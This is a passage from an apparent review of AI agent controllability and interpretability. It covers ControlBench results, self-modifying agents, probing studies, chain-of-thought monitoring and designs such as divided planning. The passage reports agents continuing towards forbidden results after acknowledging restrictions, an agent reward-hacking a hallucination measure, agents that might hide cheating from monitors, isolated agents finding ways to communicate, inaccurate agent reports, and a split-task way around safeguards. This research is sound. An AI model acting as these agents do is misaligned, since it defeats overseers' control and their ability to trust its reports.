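Li and colleagues built a test called ControlBench to measure how often agents respect explicit limits. It has 900 tasks, with 150 in each of six categories:

- gaining lasting unauthorised access to a system
- tampering with software that others trust
- running unauthorised commands on a system
- extracting hidden instructions or private settings
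- evading rules or monitoring
- gathering information about internal systems

Each task gives the agent something to do and a restriction, such as a stop signal or a limit on its permissions. The researchers had language models draft candidate tasks with tricks people use to get around safety training, such as role play or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking steps. Another model filtered the candidates, and people chose and edited the final set.

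The researchers ran the tasks on OpenClaw agents powered by GPT-5.2. The agents could edit files, run commands and use the web, and they worked in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys. An agent failed a task if it completed the forbidden behaviour, or made material progress towards it, despite the restriction. Li and colleagues tested the agent without extra safeguards, with a set of publicly available safety skills (SafeSkills), and with a system that chooses skills automatically (AutoSkills). These are the failure rates:

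| Tasks | No extra safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering internal information | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Gaining lasting access | 75% | 71% | 72% |

The rate for extracting hidden instructions was between 60% and 63% in all three cases. The figures imply that the other three categories averaged about 50% without safeguards and a little over 40% with them, so most of the improvement was in those categories. Li and colleagues think the safeguards work better against violations that are easy to recognise. Gathering information is harder to recognise as a violation because it is part of almost any ordinary task.

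The agents often acknowledged a restriction, added a warning or changed how they described the task, and then continued towards the forbidden result. They seldom just ignored the restriction. Someone who read only their replies might have thought they were complying. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often treat restrictions as preferences expressed in conversation rather than as binding orders.

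The small benefit of the safeguards may be overstated, because the protected agents had less opportunity to fail. They had 10 minutes per session and up to five retries, while the unprotected agent had 15 minutes and up to eight retries. With 900 tasks, a difference of four or five percentage points is also close to what chance could produce if the runs were independent.

A bigger limitation is that ControlBench doesn't measure how often agents disobey in normal use. The researchers selected tasks in which the request conflicted with the restriction, and many tasks used wording designed to mislead the agent, so a failure might show that the agent obeyed the wrong instruction rather than that it resisted control. The restrictions were part of the written task, so the results reflect an agent's willingness to comply, not whether an engineer could shut down its container. Li and colleagues also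 used only one language model, and they acknowledge that the test doesn't cover areas such as robotics, finance or critical infrastructure.

ControlBench is good evidence that written instructions are an unreliable way to limit a general agent, but it can't show that general agents are less controllable than narrow ones overall. It doesn't include a narrow agent, and it's hard to see how it could, because a Go program, for example, can't read a written restriction and so can't be tested on whether it obeys one.

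### Foxes and cane toads

Besides controlling an existing agent, people may want to control the open-ended search that produces agents. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether this is possible without losing the creativity that makes the search worthwhile.

In one thought experiment, two societies want to develop the same technology. In the first, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the second, a central agency tells them what to work on and restricts what they may share. The first society would probably make much more progress, but it might also discover and spread better ways to make biological weapons.

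People have had mixed results when trying to change what evolution produced. They bred wolves into dogs and made foxes tame, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". People also released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but the toads did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest.

Ecoffet and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive, but it may be useful to compare how much control people had in each example. The breeders decided which foxes reproduced and could check each generation before breeding the next. Once the toads were loose, nobody chose which ones reproduced or could call them back. Both species came from the same open-ended process, so that process's lack of a target can't explain why the foxes were easier to control.

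By this reasoning, people's control over which products of a search survive and leave the laboratory matters more than whether the search is open-ended. Developers who train a language model further and test each version are in a similar position to the fox breeders. If an agent could copy or alter itself where its developers couldn't reach it, they would lose control of it, as Australia did with its toads. The fox analogy is limited because an agent might learn to behave well only while it is being watched, which a fox can't do.

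Indirect incentives also make a search harder to steer. A breeder who wants tame foxes can select the tamest ones, but a designer who hopes that intelligence will emerge from competition for virtual food has to guess how changing the rules will affect the result. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing how well indirect incentives can steer a search by training a controller, which would receive an exact statement of what the designer wants and learn which incentives produce it.

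They also propose measuring whether a search can find good results without ever trying dangerous ones. In a simple version, a program would look for as many new ways of moving as possible without testing any that crash into a wall. Suppose an unrestricted search finds 1,000 ways of moving, 50 of which cause crashes, and a restricted search finds 900 with no crashes. The restriction has then reduced the number of harmless discoveries from 950 to 900, or by about 5%. A reduction that small would suggest that control and creativity are fairly compatible in that setting, while a reduction of 80% would suggest the opposite.

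### Can a search be safe, fast and novel?

Sheth and colleagues argue that designers of open-ended systems can have any two of safety, speed and novelty but have to limit the third. They call this an "impossible triangle", where speed is the rate at which a system produces new things. In drug discovery, safety requires slow, careful checks. In games or art, people can accept less safety because the risks are low. Self-driving cars have to be quick and reliable, so novelty matters less.

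These examples and general reasoning support the claim, but no experiment or proof does. The examples show that people set different priorities in different fields, but not that they couldn't have all three.

A weaker version is easier to defend. Suppose that people check everything a system produces, that they have $C$ hours a week for this, and that an item of novelty $\nu$ takes $h(\nu)$ hours to check properly. The system can then safely produce at most

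$$n = \frac{C}{h(\nu)}$$

items a week. If reviewers have 40 hours, and a familiar design takes one hour to check while a very unusual one takes ten, they can approve 40 familiar designs or four unusual ones. With a fixed amount of review, more novelty means less speed or less thorough checks.

But the amount of review isn't necessarily fixed. Developers can hire more reviewers or automate some checks, and some products need little checking because they can't do harm. AlphaGo's training produced new strategies quickly, and none of them endangered anyone because they could affect only a Go board. AlphaGo was open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, so it seems to be a counterexample to the triangle. The trade-off is probably real where a system's products could be dangerous and people are slow to judge them, as with new drugs or code that runs outside a laboratory.

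### Agents that change after release

Control becomes harder if the agent that people tested is no longer the one they are using. The Darwin Gödel Machine, described by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, shows how an agent can change itself. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that lets the model use tools. It then repeats a cycle:

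1. Choose an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few successful offspring so far.
2. Have the agent study records of its own attempts at programming problems and propose an improvement to itself.
3. Have the agent write this improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming problems, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

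After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. The agents had rewritten their editing tool so that it could view particular lines and replace short passages instead of whole files. They had also started making several attempts at a problem and having a language model pick the best. The underlying model's parameters and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed the same throughout.

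These changes also helped a different model. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the problems in the original agent and 59.5% in the improved one. A developer who tested the model only in the original agent would have greatly underestimated what it could do once the code around it changed.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to use the system to reduce hallucinations, where a model presents made-up information as fact. One version scored well by interfering with how the measure detected hallucinations, not by hallucinating less. This is ordinary reward hacking, but self-modification makes it more serious because an agent that builds the trick into its code can pass it on to every later version.

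Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. They never used the agents for real software work, so the system only illustrates how an agent could change after release.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a software problem. The agent may have changed by the end of a task, so even a test just before use covers only the version that starts the task.

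Sheth and colleagues point out that an open-ended system's goals can change as well as its abilities, so evidence that it was aligned at one time may not apply later. The designers' restrictions can also go out of date. For example, a rule that forbids an agent from using a certain tool is ineffective once the agent can write an equivalent.

In the conference version of their paper, they say that the safety problems of open-ended agents are different in kind from those of static or task-bounded models. This is convincing for static models, because tests of an unchanging agent don't go out of date in this way, but less convincing for task-bounded ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine was judged only by its score on programming problems, and tests of it still went out of date with every new version. A Go program that kept training on games against its users would have the same problem on a smaller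 scale.

One response is to test every new version. Zhang and colleagues tested each new agent's programming ability on ten problems, and gave the more promising agents up to 200. Checking for safety would probably take longer, because reviewers would have to look for behaviour nobody has anticipated. One run on SWE-bench created 80 new agents in about two weeks. If one person spent a day reviewing each agent for safety, the reviews would take 16 working weeks.

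## Which kind of agent is easier to see into?

Reviewers could check a new agent faster if they could see its goals and its reasons for acting, instead of inferring both from its behaviour. They can look for these in the objective its designers or users stated, in its internals (the numbers inside its neural network), or in its written reasoning, if it produces any.

| | AlphaZero | XLand agent | Language-model agent |
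|---|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | One rule, the result of the game | An exact formula that changes with each task | An instruction in plain language, on top of many different training rewards |
| Internals | Researchers can inspect them and understand a part | Researchers can use similar methods | Researchers can use similar methods, but on a far larger network |
| Written reasoning | None | None | Usually some, though it may be incomplete or misleading |

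The stated objective is easiest to read in narrow agents. AlphaZero's objective fits in one line and covers every position the program will meet. An XLand goal is just as exact, but it changes with each task, so a reader has to look it up each time. An instruction to a language-model agent leaves a lot unsaid, such as which backups a company can do without.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because an agent's learned goal can differ from its reward function, as it did in CoinRun. Researchers have to test the agent or inspect its internals to find out what goal it learned.

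### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Even a narrow agent is hard to see into. AlphaZero's chess network passes each position through 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. Nobody chose what these numbers should mean. The program learned without seeing any human games, so there was no obvious reason to expect it to represent chess the way people do.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether it does. They took concepts from the part of the Stockfish chess program that evaluates positions, and added 116 of their own, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. A computer can calculate the value $c$ of each concept for any position. For each concept and each layer, the researchers then trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to predict $c$ from the layer's activations $z$:

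$$\hat{c} = w \cdot z + b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the formula to about 100,000 positions from human games. The researchers kept the probes simple on purpose, because a more powerful one might work out the concept by itself from the location of the pieces. They scored each probe on new positions by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

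The probes detected many concepts in AlphaZero's network. Once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps, the probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Probes also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead before AlphaZero's search starts. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero a second time, the concepts developed in much the same way.

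The probes' mistakes also reflected a difference in how Stockfish and AlphaZero evaluate positions. The probe for Stockfish's evaluation was far too favourable to White in 12 positions, and in all of them White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a capture in the middle of an exchange because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero searches differently, so its network has to take the capture into account.

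McGrath and colleagues nevertheless say their results are far from a complete understanding of AlphaZero. Their probes failed on some concepts, many of them about pawns, possibly because the probing method favoured formulas that use few activations. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The network might not use it, or the probe might have detected something that merely correlates with the concept. The study also examined only the network, not the search that determines which move AlphaZero plays.

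Probes are also limited to concepts that somebody thought to look for, which matters more as agents improve. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to get around this limit. Researchers compared AlphaZero's games with human ones, found features that human games lack, and used the program's training history to pick out positions that illustrate new concepts. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied these positions, to confirm that people can understand and apply the concepts. The researchers acknowledge that they found only some of the concepts AlphaZero might have.

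By then, researchers had spent six years studying AlphaZero on chess, a game with exact rules, centuries of theory and existing software that computes many of its concepts. McGrath's co-authors included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. Few of the tasks people give to general agents offer anything comparable.

### Editing a maze-solver's aim

McGrath and colleagues found knowledge in a network but did not find a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for a goal in one of the simulated mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In this mouse's training mazes, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

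The researchers first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the fork in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. Its aim therefore seemed to depend on what was nearby, rather than always being to find the cheese or always being to go to the corner.

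Next they examined one layer about halfway through the network, which has 3.5 million parameters. The layer's 32,768 activations are arranged in 128 grids, each of which roughly maps the maze. By eye, they identified 11 grids that were active where the cheese was.

To test whether these grids affect the mouse's behaviour, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the researchers changed the activations and saw the behaviour change.

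They could even redirect the mouse by hand. Setting a single activation to a high value often made it walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. Another method was to run the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and use the difference between the two sets of activations:

$$z' = z + \alpha \, (z_{\text{cheese}} - z_{\text{no cheese}})$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but setting $\alpha = +1$ had little effect, and the researchers don't fully know why.

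The control was only partial. The researchers had trouble sending the mouse to some squares, mainly those far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find. Mini and colleagues found only part of the mechanism even though they had a small network, a single kind of maze and two candidate goals that they knew about in advance.

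### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. One careless push can make a level impossible, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game without a built-in planner or a model of how the game responds to its moves.

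The researchers first used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need, then examined how plans formed in the network's activations. When they altered those plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans appeared at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra computing time before it moved. The agent's planning resembles a search that runs forwards from the current position and backwards from the target, following many paths at once.

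Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training could produce networks that search internally, but had no confirmed example. The Sokoban agent comes close to one, although finding a plan inside it doesn't show that it explicitly represents an objective. The agent is narrow, yet no one could have learned from its reward function alone that it planned, so a simple stated objective doesn't guarantee simple internals.

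### From small networks to large ones

Researchers have applied similar methods to general agents with less success. Arghal and colleagues used probes to find the approximate position of the goal in GPT-OSS-20B's activations, but in preliminary tests, editing activations in one layer didn't change the model's moves. The model has about 20 billion parameters, thousands of times as many as the mouse, so it is unsurprising that editing one layer had less effect.

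*Transparency and AGI safety*, a forum essay that predates today's language-model agents, explains why size is a problem for one popular approach. Researchers first collect the inputs that make each neuron in a network respond most strongly. They then look for clusters of connected neurons, guess what each cluster computes, and test the guess on more inputs or by altering the network. In an image classifier, for example, one neuron responded to black-and-white pictures, and neurons that detect bright colours suppressed it. The cluster therefore seems to detect black and white by the absence of bright colours.

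Labelling neurons takes more work as the network and the amount of data grow. The approach also depends on networks being modular, with different parts doing different jobs. If every neuron responded to everything, researchers wouldn't know which ones to examine first. The labels are also a matter of judgement, because a neuron that seems to detect car doors may be responding to something else that usually appears with them.

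The essay also conjectures, more hopefully, that more capable systems could be easier to interpret. The world consists largely of separate objects that combine in regular ways, so a network that models it well might divide its work along the same lines. AlphaZero partly fits this conjecture, since its internal representations matched many human concepts even though it had never seen human play. But it also had concepts that human play lacks, and those took much more effort to find.

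### Why a capable general agent must contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned how its environment works. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can recover this knowledge without access to its internals.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent sees all of it, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent must have at least two actions and receive its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then the hall", or a choice between such sequences. Whatever the goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

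The recovery works by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with some probability $P$ that the observer doesn't know. The observer gives the robot the goal of either pressing the green button and then having the door open at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or pressing the red button and then having it open more than $k$ times. The robot has to choose a button before it starts pushing the door, so its choice reveals which result it treats as more likely.

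The observer repeats this with different values of $k$. If the door opens 30% of the time, an ideal robot presses red for every $k$ up to 29 and green from 30 onwards. The observer can infer from the switch at 30 out of 100 that $P$ is about 0.3. Doing the same for every state, action and possible result gives the observer a full table of the environment's probabilities, which is a world model.

Real agents make mistakes, so the switch may come a little early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate $\hat{P}$ is at most

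$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate may be off by up to 24 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of up to 11 steps. The limit falls to about 7 points with 101 steps and about 2 with 1,001. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model, as long as it is competent at long enough goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. If an event has a 1% chance, the estimate from an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of 101 steps could be off by 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent might know nothing about the event.

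The researchers tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that act partly at random, the guarantee is looser and requires $\delta$ to be below one half.

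This brings the theorem closer to agents such as those in XLand, which receive their goals as inputs and see only what is in front of them. It still doesn't closely match a language-model agent working in the real world, because it assumes that the agent can always return to an earlier state. Many real-world steps are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent achieves its goals perfectly, its behaviour may reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which can't take a goal as an input. General agents are more transparent than narrow ones in this one respect, because people can probe them with different goals.

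### A world model is not a goal

Knowing what an agent has learned about the world doesn't reveal what it will do with that knowledge. A taxi driver and a burglar may know the same streets equally well. Richens and colleagues set out how their result relates to two older problems, each of which uses two pieces of information to find a third:

| Problem | What the observer knows | What the observer works out |
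|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Behaviour |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and behaviour | Goal |
| Recovering a world model | Behaviour and goal | World model |

The observer supplies the agent's goal, so the procedure doesn't discover it. The procedure also assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it receives. An agent with a hidden aim could do every assigned task well during the questioning, and the observer would get an accurate world model but learn nothing about the hidden aim.

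An observer could then try inverse reinforcement learning, using the recovered world model and the agent's behaviour to infer its goal. But according to Richens and colleagues, this can fully determine a goal only if the observer knows the best behaviour in several environments. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues couldn't tell the possible goals apart in CoinRun until they altered the levels.

The recovered model describes the environment, which may differ from what the agent believes about it. To recover the agent's beliefs, the observer has to assume that it acts on them fairly consistently. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan.

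Richens and colleagues still think that extracting an agent's world model could help with safety. People find it hard to audit an agent that understands a domain better than they do, such as one that designs new materials. If they could extract its model of the domain, they could use that model to predict the results of a proposed plan. The model would also become more accurate as the agent became more capable, whereas most forms of oversight become harder. But nobody has a version of the procedure that works at this scale, and the researchers leave developing one to future work.

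### Reasoning in words

Language-model agents are the only ones that give reasons in words. AlphaZero's developers can log every continuation its search examines, but the log contains only moves and numbers. A language-model agent usually writes out intermediate steps before it acts. On hard problems, these steps can be part of how it reaches an answer, which makes them more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards.

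Sheth and colleagues recommend making open-ended systems reason in natural language, so that people can inspect their decisions and detect failures. They also suggest training a system to explain what it produces to a weaker model, which stands in for a human overseer. To save people's time, a monitor that uses little compute could check everything and pass anything suspicious to one that uses more.

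The Hugging Face attack shows how useful an agent's written reasoning can be. METR examined the agents' reasoning along with their actions and concluded that their goal was to learn how the scorer worked. KataGo leaves no written reasoning, so researchers have to work out from its moves and its network why it overlooks a threatened ring of stones.

But a readable record helps only if people can get through it and recognise what matters. OpenAI missed the significance of the agents' messages, and METR had too much material to analyse without AI.

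What a model writes can differ from what it does, so Sheth and colleagues go too far when they call natural-language reasoning inherently interpretable. Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should measure its blocks again, then didn't. The agents in ControlBench often acknowledged a restriction and still carried on towards the forbidden result. In these cases a reader could at least compare the words with the actions, but a reason the model never wrote down is harder to notice.

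A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a monitor reads an agent's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Its chance of catching a case is

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{written})$$

If the agent's written reasoning mentions 80% of its misbehaviour and the monitor flags 90% of those cases, the monitor catches 72% of all cases. A perfect monitor would catch 80%. Developers can catch more than that only by getting the agent to write down more of its reasoning.

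Training could instead make an agent's reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. If developers punish an agent whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it might stop cheating, or it might just stop mentioning it. Both would earn the same reward if the cheating went unnoticed. CoinRun had the same ambiguity, but here the agent's silence would also make it harder for people to detect cheating by reading its reasoning.

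The working text also differs from the final report an agent gives its user. In OpenAI's recent Astra models, this report was sometimes inaccurate or incomplete. Users who read only the report may see less of an agent's reasons than its developers can.

### New architectures and lost histories

Open-ended search raises two further problems. One is that it may produce types of network that existing tools don't fit. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that researchers develop interpretability methods for particular architectures and that these methods often require manual analysis. An ambitious search might produce entirely new architectures with their own ways of learning, just as evolution produced brains. Neuroscientists still can't explain how the brain works as a whole, despite studying it for a long time. Ecoffet and colleagues fear that even a moderately complex new architecture could take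 enormous effort to understand, and they call for methods that work automatically on unfamiliar designs.

The problem doesn't apply to every system that people call open-ended. XLand's tasks were open-ended, but DeepMind's researchers chose the network's design. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote only the code around its language model. People can read code much more easily than a network's parameters, so a search that produces code may leave a clearer record than ordinary training does. Narrow training can also have this problem if it uses a new kind of network.

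The other problem is that researchers may be unable to reconstruct how an agent came about. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system's history is hard to reproduce because the system has no clear training objective and researchers can't recreate all the feedback it received. They give the example of a search that starts from random images and evolves pictures of recognisable objects. There are so many possible images that a second search would be unlikely to arrive at the same ones.

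It is also difficult to tell what caused a particular result in an open-ended system. With an ordinary model, researchers can change one thing in the input and see whether the answer changes. In an open-ended system, the effects of a small change cascade and mix with random events, so a different outcome doesn't show that the change caused it. Researchers could compare averages across many copies run with and without the change, but this would be expensive.

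This problem is less serious if the search runs entirely inside a computer, because its designers can save the random numbers and replay it exactly. They can't do that if the search depends on live websites or people's choices. The same problem arises when an agent alters itself while people use it, as one OpenClaw agent reportedly did, unless someone keeps a log.

However, researchers may not need an exact replay to understand an agent. AlphaZero's two training runs involved different games of chess, but the same chess concepts emerged at similar stages. If repeated runs of an open-ended search also produced agents with similar concepts, researchers could learn much about one agent by studying another.

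### Is generality to blame, or size and skill?

Narrow agents appear easier to inspect than general ones. Researchers could redirect a mouse by changing one number, but they couldn't change a language model's moves by editing activations in one layer. However, the two networks differ enormously in size, and the researchers used different methods. Narrow agents also differ greatly from one another. Researchers could partly edit the mouse's aim, whereas AlphaZero's play contains concepts that grandmasters had to study. AlphaZero is as narrow as the mouse but far more skilful, so skill can make an agent harder to understand even if the agent is narrow.

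People also tend to understand a narrow agent's task better. McGrath and colleagues had an existing list of chess concepts to look for, and Mini and colleagues knew that the mouse was choosing between the cheese and the corner. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant concepts or possible goals for an agent that does office work. This disadvantage does come with generality, because a wider range of tasks involves more concepts. It may be smaller for language models, which learn from human writing and so probably share many human concepts.

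Generality could also make it easier to find where an agent represents the goal it was given. Mini and colleagues found the grids that track the cheese by looking at activations with the cheese in different places. Researchers could similarly keep an XLand agent's scene fixed, change only the goal in its input and record which activations change. They couldn't do this with a CoinRun agent, because it has no goal input. The method would find only the goal that people gave the agent, not one it picked up in training.

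To separate these causes, researchers could train networks of the same design and size on one XLand game, on a hundred and on a million. They would stop training each network when it reached a given level of skill at a game all of them had learned, then apply the same probes and edits to each. If the edits worked less well on the more broadly trained networks, generality itself would be making them harder to understand. If the edits worked equally well, the difficulty with language models would more likely come from their size and skill.

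## Which designs try to combine generality with predictability?

Developers don't need to know exactly why general agents are hard to understand before they try to build more predictable ones. Researchers have proposed several designs, and each gives something up:

| Design | Main problem it addresses | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Train agents to obey | Unknown goal | Agents that use their own judgement about what to do |
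| Start training in rich settings and finish in simple ones | Unknown goal | The easiest way to train the later stages |
| Divide planning, judging and acting | Opacity and weak control | Speed and convenience |
| Avoid systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent | Weak control | The most capable agents |
| Build a system that predicts but doesn't act | Unknown goal | Work done without people |
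| Accept imperfect behaviour | None, since it lowers the standard | Guarantees |
| Keep testing and supervising after release | Poor prediction and weak control | Speed and labour |

### Training for obedience

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo suggests making obedience one of the core motivations that agents acquire in open-ended training. People, or characters standing in for them, would give instructions inside the simulated world, and agents would receive large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions would often conflict with what the agents already tended to do, so that only obedience would consistently earn rewards.

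He develops the idea in *Shaping safer goals*, a series of essays whose proposals he calls speculative brainstorming. One of them splits the work between two agents:

1. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task that is too complicated for it to do alone.
2. A worker earns the same reward as the planner but sees only the planner's short commands and feedback.
3. The instructions and the reward change during the episode, so the worker has to keep listening.
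4. Each worker trains on many tasks and with many planners, so that it doesn't learn to obey just one.

The hope is that for any other goal the worker might learn, some task will make pursuing that goal less rewarding than following commands. CoinRun gives this some support, since a little variety in the coin's position made agents pursue the coin far more often. Nobody seems to have tested the full proposal.

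Readers of *Multi-agent safety* pointed out that an agent might obey only as a means to something else. For example, an agent that cares only about resources will give away 10 units when told to if the penalty for refusing is 50. An agent that values obedience for its own sake would do the same, so even an instruction that conflicts with the first agent's goal doesn't reveal the difference. Outside the simulation, where nobody imposes the penalty, the two agents could behave very differently.

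Ngo replies that obedience training could start early, before other motivations have developed much, but he agrees that the concern is real. He also worries that agents might learn to obey other simulated agents but not humans. One reader described how this could happen. If agents benefit from obeying a voice from the sky, a rival can climb a tree and shout "bring food". Training would then favour agents that distrust any instruction in an unfamiliar format. This distrust might protect them against prompt injection but could also make them ignore a real person who phrases a request differently.

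*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), an essay that favours obedient AI, warns that good enough guarantees of obedience may not arrive in time, even if the technical problem can be solved.

### From dangerous settings to safer ones

Another of Ngo's proposals concerns the order of training. He ranks four settings from the safest to the most dangerous:

- answering questions correctly, as a language model
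- doing a range of limited tasks, such as games
- doing general tasks in large simulations for long periods
- competing with other agents.

He thinks the dangerous settings are also the easiest for developing general intelligence. Developers could therefore start by training an agent in competition with others, then move it to safer settings as it became more capable.

This would work only if the main difficulty with the safer settings is getting started in them. Ngo gives the example of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two but later earned a degree from Harvard. He suggests she could learn from so little input because evolution had already prepared her brain for learning. He admits he knows little about deafblindness, so the example is only an intuition.

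The agent would also have to lose any dangerous motivations it had picked up in the early settings. This seems less likely, since Ngo expects core motivations to be hard to remove. He suggests that, before each move to a new setting, researchers cut out the parts of the network responsible for pursuing goals. He thinks this would need only crude interpretability tools, but Mini and colleagues couldn't find everything that tracked the cheese in a small maze-solving network.

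Developers of language-model agents currently go in the opposite direction, from predicting text to acting in complex settings. There is some evidence that the order of tasks affects safety in narrow reinforcement learning. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão et al., 2025) describes a method that chooses training tasks, starting with those on which the agent breaks few safety limits. It led to fewer violations during training than the alternatives the researchers tried. But this method puts safer tasks first, unlike Ngo's order, and the researchers measured broken limits rather than lasting motivations.

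### Dividing the work

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes what he calls the open agency model. Instead of having one agent plan and carry out a large project, people would split the project between components with different roles. For a new factory, the process might run like this:

1. People describe the goal in a prompt, and several generative models write different plans.
2. Other models compare the plans and help people choose one.
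3. Separate agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline.
4. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

The division is by role rather than ability, so a very capable model could fill any of the roles. Drexler sees no need for this division in narrow tasks such as driving or board games, where a single agent is efficient and causes few problems.

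In Drexler's model, the goal is in the prompt, where anyone can read it, and no component needs a long-term goal of its own. Components have to write out their plans for the next component to use, so people can usually read the plans too, and critics can reject a badly explained one. Drexler offers no experiments, but he points out that people already use AI this way for small jobs such as travel planning, where the system suggests options and makes only the bookings they approve.

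Much depends on whether the critics make independent mistakes. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. But copies of one model may share blind spots. If the critics give identical verdicts on a fifth of dangerous plans and judge the rest independently, they all miss

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1^3 \approx 2.1\%$$

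which is about 20 times as many.

Safe components also don't guarantee a safe whole. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that got around an AI model's safeguards by splitting a cyber campaign between sub-agents. Dividing the work can therefore hide its purpose as well as reveal it, unless some component has access to the entire plan. Separation between agents can also fail, as in the Hugging Face attack, when agents that OpenAI meant to be isolated found a way to communicate.

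### The economic reply

Even if divided systems are safer, companies may not use them. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will outcompete tools, which only give people information or advice. An agent can act without waiting for a person, and it can learn what data to gather, what to compute and how to use outside software or memory. Gwern therefore expects agents to become both more intelligent and more useful than tools, so reliance on tools would be unlikely to last. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are building agents because their customers want them.

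Gwern's argument about tools and agents in general applies only partly to Drexler's model, which includes agents that act but restricts them to limited tasks. Drexler also argues that merging planning, decisions, work and auditing would have significant drawbacks in large projects and that the gain in simplicity would be illusory.

A simple calculation shows when each of them is likely to be right. If separate checks lower the chance of a failure by $\Delta p$, the failure would cost a company $L$, and the checks cost $c$, they pay for themselves when

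$$\Delta p \times L > c$$

If checks lower the chance of a $10 million failure from 2% to 0.5%, they are worth $150,000 to the company. For a $10,000 failure, they are worth only $150, and the company will probably choose a unified agent. The company may also leave out harm to other people when it estimates $L$. Competition would then favour unified agents even in some cases where divided ones would be better for society, so Gwern's argument is a good reason to expect safer designs to need support from laws or customers.

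### Restricting the combination

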